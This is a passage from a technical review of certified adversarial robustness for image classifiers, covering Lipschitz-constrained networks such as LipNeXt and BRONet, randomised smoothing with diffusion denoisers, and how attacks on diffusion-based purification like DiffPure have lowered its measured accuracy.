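SortNet belongs to a family of networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. Whatever weights training produces, a small change to the input can change the output only by a limited amount. SortNet's bound uses the ℓ∞ norm, while most of the family uses the ℓ2 norm, as do the results below unless stated otherwise.

A known Lipschitz constant lets a network certify an image with almost no extra computation. The network classifies and certifies the image in the same forward pass, plus one subtraction and one division. By comparison, Kaulen and colleagues needed 227 hours to verify their SABR networks at 2/255, even with a short time limit per image. Each image gets its own certified radius, so a single pass over the test set gives the certified accuracy at every budget. The guarantee is deterministic, unlike those that rely on random sampling.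 The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the least computation currently known for a robustness guarantee.

### From a margin to a certificate

Write z(x) for the logits, and suppose that they are K-Lipschitz, so that for any two inputs

‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖₂.

If the network predicts class y with logit margin m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·K) can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, and the argument is short. Take any rival class j, and let Δ = z(x + δ) − z(x) be the change in the logits. The lead of y over j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

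|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2·‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2·K·‖δ‖₂.

The lead starts at m or more, so if √2·K·‖δ‖₂ is less than m, the lead stays positive against every rival, which completes the proof. The factor √2 allows for the attacker's best case, in which the correct logit falls and the rival's rises by equal amounts.

If m = 0.5 and K = 1, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. This image is therefore certified at 72/255 but not at 108/255, which would require a margin of about 0.6.

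These budgets are small. The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is three and a half times larger than 36/255.

### A limit that holds everywhere

Unlike the gradient penalties described earlier, which act only near the training images, the constant K applies to every pair of inputs.

Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network, a ResNet-56, classified the image with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 reduced the margin to zero, an average fall of about 145 per unit of distance. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance. The 1-Lipschitz network therefore had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, despite its far smaller margin.

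A global limit also restricts the network in regions where no real image lies. It rules out functions that are steep only in those regions, where steepness does no harm, and so leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

### Why multiplying layer norms is loose

The certificate requires a value for K. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. An upper bound is easy to compute, because a chain of layers can't stretch a distance by more than the product of the layers' individual limits. The limit is 1 for a ReLU and, for a linear layer, the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

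In an ordinary network this product is usually far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 2. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. With twenty such layers the bound is about a million and the true constant is still 1. The product is accurate only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. According to the review of Lipschitz methods by Luo and colleagues, if these directions were random and independent, each extra wide layer would inflate the bound by a factor of about π. Real layers aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

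Orthogonal layers avoid the problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which means it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Orthogonal layers stretch no direction more than any other, so they have no directions of greatest stretch that could be misaligned, and the product of their norms is exactly 1 for any number of layers.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the product bound was on a small digit classifier. In the undefended network, the bound was about 40 times the largest slope they could find. After they trained the network to keep the bound low relative to its margins, the ratio fell to 1.4 and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, half of the images had an adversarial example within a distance of 0.97 in the undefended network.

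Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, gives tighter bounds for ordinary networks. But the computation grows with the cube of the number of units, so it is impractical for large networks.

### From penalties to orthogonal layers

The earliest methods penalised the weights. In 2017, Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato added the squared spectral norm of every layer to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and others introduced the same year, use the penalty

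(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

which pulls every layer towards orthogonality.

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and found that neither penalty improved robustness much. Under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 20.35% with the spectral penalty and 17.92% with the Parseval penalty, against 20.98% with ordinary weight decay. One reason is that batch normalisation undoes the shrinking of the weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues included batch normalisation in their estimate of K and added √2·c·K to every wrong logit during training, so the loss was low only if the margin was large enough to withstand a perturbation of length c. Their network reached 55.11% accuracy under the same attack, but its clean accuracy fell from about 98.3% to 96.38%.

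A penalty brings the weights close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee exact orthogonality. Later methods compute each layer's weights from parameters V in a way that always makes the weights orthogonal, so V can take any value during training.

The Cayley transform, which Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter applied to convolutions in 2021, starts from A = V − Vᵀ and sets

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing A reverses its sign, which swaps I − A and I + A, so the factors in QᵀQ cancel to leave the identity. With two channels and off-diagonal entries of ±a, Q is a rotation by 2·arctan(a), so a = 1 gives a quarter turn.

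Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), from 2021, uses the matrix exponential Q = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). In practice, implementations must stop the series after a few terms, so the layer can stretch distances slightly, which would make its certificates wrong.

SLL, from 2023, gives up orthogonality but keeps the limit. Its layer is

x − 2V T⁻¹ ReLU(Vᵀx + b),

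where T is a diagonal matrix computed from V and large enough that V T⁻¹ Vᵀ lengthens no vector. The derivative of the subtracted term then has eigenvalues between 0 and 2. The derivative of the whole layer has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer can't increase any distance.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built BRONet from reflections:

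Q = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the subspace spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting twice this projection from the vector reflects it and preserves its length. The formula needs no truncated series, and VᵀV, the matrix to invert, is small because V has fewer columns than rows. A single reflection can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but this didn't seem to limit deep networks.

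Convolutions need an extra step, because making the filter orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. The Cayley and BRONet layers first take a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. They then apply their formula to each matrix. *Orthogonium*, a 2026 software library, collects many of these layers with a common interface.

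The choice of layer made little difference when Lai and colleagues put seven kinds into one architecture and trained them with 4 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 76.8% for SLL, 77.7% for Cayley, 78.2% for SOC and 78.3% for BRONet's layer. Ordinary convolutions with a penalty on the estimated Lipschitz constant reached 78.1%. Some layers, including Cayley, had to be used in shallower networks because of memory limits, so even these small gaps may not be due to the layers themselves. The synthetic images mattered much more, since BRONet reached only 70.6% without them.

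### Activations that preserve length

The ReLUs between orthogonal layers never increase a distance, but they can shorten vectors by setting negative values to zero. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (−4, 3), which has length 5, into (0, 3), which has length 3. The gradient loses the same components during backpropagation. Over many layers, the output changes much more slowly than the limit allows, which also shrinks the margins.

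In 2019, Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proposed sorting the values instead. Their simplest version, MaxMin, takes units in pairs and puts the larger value first, so (−4, 3) becomes (3, −4). Reordering a vector doesn't change its length. They proved that networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, although the proof covers only the ℓ∞ norm and a single output.

ReLUs can still work in layers with a skip connection, such as SLL layers, because the input also passes through unchanged. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

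### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can have valid certificates whose radii are too small to be useful. With K fixed, the radius depends only on the margin, so the training loss has to encourage margins large enough for the radius to cover the perturbation budget.

A common method subtracts an offset ξ from the correct logit and divides all logits by a temperature T before computing the cross-entropy loss. An offset of √2·ε treats each training image as if an attacker had already used the whole perturbation budget. Raising the temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert's 2022 AOL network is an extreme case, with 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255, while BRONet has 81.6% and 42.5%.

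Lai and colleagues argue that the margins of a Lipschitz network can't all keep growing. A small K limits how closely the network can fit a large dataset, so widening the margin on an easy image uses capacity that harder images need. Their logit annealing loss is

L = −T(1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature. As p approaches 1, the factor (1 − p)^β removes almost all the remaining incentive to widen the margin. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284. Adding a direct reward for wide margins to cross-entropy gave 0.275.

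### LipNeXt's orthogonal updates

Until 2026 most Lipschitz networks were small, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt* by changing the optimiser and removing convolutions.

LipNeXt has no free parameters V to convert. It stores each orthogonal matrix X directly and moves it from one orthogonal matrix to another. Without the momentum and scaling of the Adam optimiser, an update goes as follows:

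1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
2. Form S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2, which removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality.
3. Replace X with X·exp(−ηS), where η is the learning rate.

The exponential is orthogonal for the same reason as in SOC, so multiplying an orthogonal matrix by it gives another orthogonal matrix. LipNeXt exponentiates only one small step, whereas SOC has to exponentiate a whole parameter matrix. The first three terms of the series are accurate enough when the step's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, and LipNeXt adds more terms for larger steps.

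The remaining errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data, LipNeXt replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It also stabilises training by periodically returning to an earlier X and applying half of the accumulated steps, because averaging the earlier and current matrices would break orthogonality. On CIFAR-10, removing either measure lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 by just under one percentage point.

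### Shifts in place of convolutions

Transformers combine information from different parts of an image with attention, which multiplies the input by itself. Its slope therefore grows without limit as the input grows, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Hu and colleagues used shifts because a filter that acts on one channel and preserves length can only move the image and perhaps flip its sign. To see why, apply the filter to an image with a single bright pixel, which produces a copy of the filter at that position. Two images with different bright pixels are at right angles, and a length-preserving filter must keep them so. If the filter had several non-zero values, one could place the two pixels so that the copies overlapped only where the first value of one met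 the last value of the other. Their dot product would then be non-zero, which is a contradiction. (This assumes that the filter spans no more than about half the image, as most do.)

Each LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ( M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b ),

where X is now the block's input, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels, and p encodes position. The shift S moves a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and passes the others through. With half the channels instead, it is equivalent to MaxMin apart from a rotation before and after.

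Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 73.2% with a quarter of the channels shifted, 67.4% with all of them shifted and 53.6% with none. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases information about where things were.

### Results and scaling

The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
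|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | no | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
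| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At a similar size and without synthetic images, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at the smallest budget and 3.4 at the largest. Making LipNeXt four times larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Synthetic images solved this, as they did for adversarial training. Even with synthetic images, doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at the two larger budgets.

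The certificates are weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. A perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 1.9/255 stays within an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, so the largest network is certified against such changes on at least 55.8% of images. Networks trained directly for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 reach about 65% without synthetic images.

On ImageNet, at a budget of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. BRONet reached 49.3% and 37.6% with 86 million parameters, or 52.3% and 40.7% with synthetic training images, which LipNeXt didn't use. LipNeXt therefore leads the best BRONet by almost five points in clean accuracy but only half a point in certified accuracy. For a budget of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of the same size, which scored 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified. An earlier network with 51 million parameters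 scored 18.8% and 14.2%.

They studied scaling on 400 of the ImageNet classes with a budget of 1. At a depth of 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameter count through extra width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but only to 26.8% with 128. With a fixed total of a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

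LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, the billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet takes 10.5 minutes with less than a tenth of the parameters. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision, whereas LipNeXt can train in 16-bit arithmetic.

The certificate is proved for exact arithmetic, so it may not hold at low precision. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the code for an earlier Lipschitz method, in which one network was "certified" on 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58 even though attacks succeeded within that radius. A common way of estimating spectral norms also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids that estimate, but its claim that K = 1 depends on rounding errors staying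 negligible throughout the network.

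## Adding noise at test time and removing perturbations

All the defences described so far need special training, and Lipschitz networks also need special layers. A test-time defence leaves the trained classifier unchanged. It alters the input before classification, or combines the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of the input.

This approach can protect a large classifier that was not trained to be robust. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, 2022) placed an off-the-shelf diffusion model in front of an off-the-shelf image classifier, without retraining either, and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This was 14 percentage points above the best earlier certified result from any method.

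### The smoothing theorem

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Every colour value receives its own random draw with standard deviation σ. Mathias Lécuyer and others first used this idea to certify ImageNet classifiers, but their bound was loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. Suppose that under noise f returns class A with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g returns A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

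R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 means that 90% of that distribution lies below 1.28. If p_B takes its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. It rises to 1.16 at p_A = 0.99 and falls to 0.13 at p_A = 0.6. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random perturbation drowns out the small adversarial one.

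The proof asks how badly an unknown f could behave. Fix a perturbation δ, and suppose we know only that f returns A for 90% of the noisy copies of x. The worst f would label those copies A while labelling as few noisy copies of x + δ as possible A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, gives the best way to do this: assign A first to the points that are least likely around x + δ relative to their likelihood around x. For a point x′, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

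exp( ( δ·(x′ − x) − ‖δ‖²/2 ) / σ² ),

which depends only on how far x′ lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. In the example, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64. Moving the centre of the noise towards it by ‖δ‖ leaves class A with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

A perturbation of length 0.5 lowers A's share of the vote from 90% to 61%, so A still wins. The share falls to 50% at a length of 0.64.

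The argument assumes nothing about f, which can have any size or architecture and can even be random. The two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because f might be that linear classifier. Smoothing is also related to the Lipschitz networks of the previous section. If h(x) is the probability that f returns a given class under noise, Φ⁻¹(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Averaging over noise therefore limits how fast this quantity can change, but does not restrict the network's weights. The guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm, and a later section explains why smoothing does much worse for ℓ∞.

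### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

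For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. Using a confidence bound reduces the radius only slightly when the sample is large. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the radius falls to about 0.55.

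Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies agree, the best available bound is 0.001^(1/n), which gives a radius of 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000. Certifying larger radii therefore takes more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the image, and 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. The procedure then tests statistically whether the leading class is truly ahead of the runner-up, and abstains if the result is unclear. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who can't change the winning class may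 still bring the vote close enough to a tie to cause an abstention.

Even a hundred forward passes are too many for some uses. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose rejecting suspicious inputs instead, which runs 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing on ImageNet. Their detectors flag inputs with small logit margins, because a small perturbation can't carry an image far past the decision boundary. But many clean images have small margins too. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of the clean inputs to an ordinary network and 32.2% of those to an adversarially trained one.

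### Training on noise and denoising

The theorem holds for every classifier, but the radius is useful only if f usually classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary classifiers don't, because they weren't trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ. SmoothAdv, which Hadi Salman and others introduced in 2019, also trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 63.4%.

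*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by placing a specially trained denoiser in front of it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

Carlini and colleagues realised that a diffusion model already is such a denoiser, because it has learned to estimate the noise in an image at many noise levels. For each noisy copy, their method works as follows:

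1. Find the diffusion step t whose noise level matches σ, so that √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) = σ. Here ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion process replaces the image with noise.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √ᾱ_t, so that it has the scale the model expects at that step.
3. Have the model estimate the noise in a single pass, and subtract it.
4. Classify the result.

The vote and the confidence bound stay the same. Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, but one pass is much faster and avoids accumulating errors.

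### Covariate shift

A denoised image still differs from the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the result of one-pass denoising as

x̂ = x + σ( ε − ε̂ ),

where ε is the true noise, scaled to a standard deviation of one, and ε̂ is the model's estimate. Any error in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and denoised images grew steadily with the noise level. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, which statisticians call covariate shift.

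Carlini and colleagues had already tried fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues make those images harder to classify. They draw random noise, change it by one gradient step that raises the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune on the resulting image. This is adversarial training in which the attack alters the noise instead of the picture.

The first table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four ℓ2 radii.

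| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Specially trained denoiser | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion, ordinary classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned on hard cases | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

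On CIFAR-10, an unmodified classifier does little better than one trained on noise. SmoothAdv, which uses no denoiser, is the best at the two smaller radii. The hard cases help at larger radii, but the diffusion results in the last three rows come from 500 test images, so their standard error is about two points. Smoothing compares well with Lipschitz networks, though it takes far more computation per image. SmoothAdv reaches 63.4% at a radius of 0.5, while the largest LipNeXt, even with synthetic training images, reaches 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

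Diffusion denoising has a much clearer advantage on ImageNet:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion, ordinary classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned classifier | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned on hard cases | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last three rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who certified only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of up to five points. The hard cases helped at every radius, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 62% for the ordinary classifier is well below the 71% that Carlini and colleagues reported. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier and tested no noise level below σ = 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues got their best result at this radius with σ = 0.25.

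At a radius of 1, even the untouched classifier reaches 54%, more than twice the 22.4% of the LipNeXt trained for that radius. Some of the difference comes from the classifier, a modern transformer with extensive pretraining. The main benefit of smoothing is that it can use such a classifier.

### Guided denoising with a certificate

Denoising in one pass produces blurry images when the noise level σ is large. Denoising in many steps produces sharper images, but the added detail may belong to the wrong object. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lets the diffusion model use the input repeatedly during denoising and still provides a robustness certificate.

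Their method starts from pure noise. At each step, the model predicts the finished image x̂₀, and the method moves this prediction part of the way towards the real input x:

x̂₀ ← (1 − s)·x̂₀ + s·x.

It then adds new noise and moves to the next step. Each such correction lets through a little of the input, including any adversarial perturbation, so the certificate requires a limit on the total amount let through.

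The limit comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised computation can reveal about its input. Viewing the input several times with independent noise levels σ₁, σ₂, … is equivalent, for the certificate, to viewing it once with noise level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Four views with σ = 2, for example, count as one view with σ = 1. The method keeps a running total for each pixel and stops the corrections when the total would exceed the chosen limit. Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives the radius for the overall σ.

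On 250 ImageNet images, the guided method beat one-pass denoising only when the noise was heavy. At σ = 1.5, it returned the correct class without abstaining on 46.8% of images, compared with 38.4% for one-pass denoising, but at σ = 1 it scored 60.4% against 62.0%. Most of the gain at σ = 1.5 seems to come from denoising in many steps and voting, because DensePure, an earlier method that does both without guidance, scored 45.6%. The remaining 1.2 points amount to three images. These scores are certified accuracies at a radius of zero, so they don't show whether the method certifies more images at useful radii.

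### Purification without a certificate

Certification requires thousands of noisy copies. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used only one. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Mix the image with noise: x_t = √α·x + √(1 − α)·ε, where α depends on a chosen diffusion time t.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t to 0 in many small steps, each of which adds a little fresh noise.
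3. Give the resulting image to an ordinary classifier.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" proposes adding noise to an image and then removing it with a diffusion model. The paper proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images never increases as noise is added. Enough noise should therefore remove the effect of the perturbation, but too much also removes the object. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified and the clean image, and the bound grows with the noise level t, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise). The paper uses t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Neither theorem guarantees a correct label for an image designed to defeat the purifier.

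DiffPure's reported results were better than those of adversarial training at the time. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, it scored 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of that size without extra data scored 65.24% under the same attack on the same sample of 512 images. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.93% with a ResNet-50 and 44.39% with a WideResNet-50-2. It needed no advance information about the attack, and in the original tests the same purifier also withstood ℓ2 perturbations and small spatial distortions. Nie and colleagues noted that purification is too slow for real-time use and that diffusion models are sensitive to changes in colour.

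In one of their own experiments, replacing the random denoising process with an equivalent deterministic one reduced accuracy under attack from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. It could equally mean that the attack was poorly suited to random defences, in which case the higher figure would overstate the defence's robustness.

DiffPure is closely related to diffusion smoothing. A majority vote over many DiffPure runs is a smoothed classifier, so the theorem gives it an ℓ2 certificate, but a single run has no such guarantee. Even the vote's certificate would seldom cover all the perturbations allowed in these tests, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well beyond the radii in the table above.

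### Attacks through the whole process

Attacking DiffPure properly requires the gradient of the loss through the entire purification. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every denoising step, which soon exhausts a graphics card's memory. The random noise also changes the gradient on each run, so attackers average over several runs, usually 20. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists memory, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients as the reasons standard attacks had failed.

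Nie and colleagues dealt with the memory problem with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead backpropagated directly through a process with fewer, larger denoising steps. Using PGD with averaged gradients, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used the adjoint method. AutoAttack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.60%. The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that uses the input to guide denoising, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Its earlier score came from an attack that replaced the purifier's gradient with a crude approximation.

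Later attacks differentiate the full process by checkpointing, which saves only the image at each step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but the attack takes about twice as long. Using this method, *ADBM* (2024) measured a robust accuracy of 45.83% for DiffPure and found that more iterations or more averaging didn't lower it further.

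Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured 42.75% accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images. On 100 ImageNet images, accuracy was 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2, down from the original 40.93% and 44.39%. The accuracy of an older purifier based on an energy model fell from 54.90% under an approximate attack to 6.08% under the full-gradient attack.

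The measured accuracy of a random defence also depends on how it is scored. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and checked each result with a single purification, which gave accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Averaging over 50 purifications reduced the spread. Averaging also favours the prediction that most runs would make, so it can raise or lower accuracy. It raised DiffPure's accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, but lowered it slightly under the ℓ∞ attack.

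A single run also understates the risk if an attacker can resubmit the same image until the random noise lets the attack succeed, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer*. If a purified image is misclassified one time in ten, the chance of at least one error in ten independent attempts is 65%.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, tested both possibilities on 256 images. They corrected several errors in earlier checkpointing code, such as a rounding mismatch between the time steps of the forward and backward passes. They then attacked DiffPure and scored it in two ways, by the majority label over ten purifications and by whether any of the ten failed. The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has changed with the evaluation.

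| Evaluation | Gradient | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | One purification | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Full process | One purification | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Full process | Average of 50 | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full process | Majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Full process | All 10 must be correct | 17.19% |

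The classifiers and test samples differ somewhat between rows, so gaps of a few points mean little. The large drop came from better gradients, and the last drop from a stricter definition of success. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how an evaluation should treat randomness. The majority or single-run score may be reasonable for a login system that blocks users after a few attempts. The score in the last row is a better fit for a spam filter that anyone can query without limit.

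Even the more favourable of the corrected scores put DiffPure near the 44.04% scored by the first PGD-trained network from 2017, and almost 30 points below the current adversarial training record of 73.71%. However, its clean accuracy remains high, averaging 93.33% over 50 runs by Du and colleagues.

It is not clear that newer purifiers avoid this problem. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues found that the original attack had no meaningful gradient, because guidance requires second derivatives, which the software leaves out by default. When they used the correct gradient and took a majority vote over 128 copies, accuracy was 25.78%.

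*NADD* (2026), a purifier that amplifies the noise, is easier to test properly because its sampler has only 38 steps. This allowed its evaluation to compute full gradients, which it averaged over 20 runs. Outsiders would still need a lot of computing time to repeat such tests. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 graphics processors and covered 64 images.

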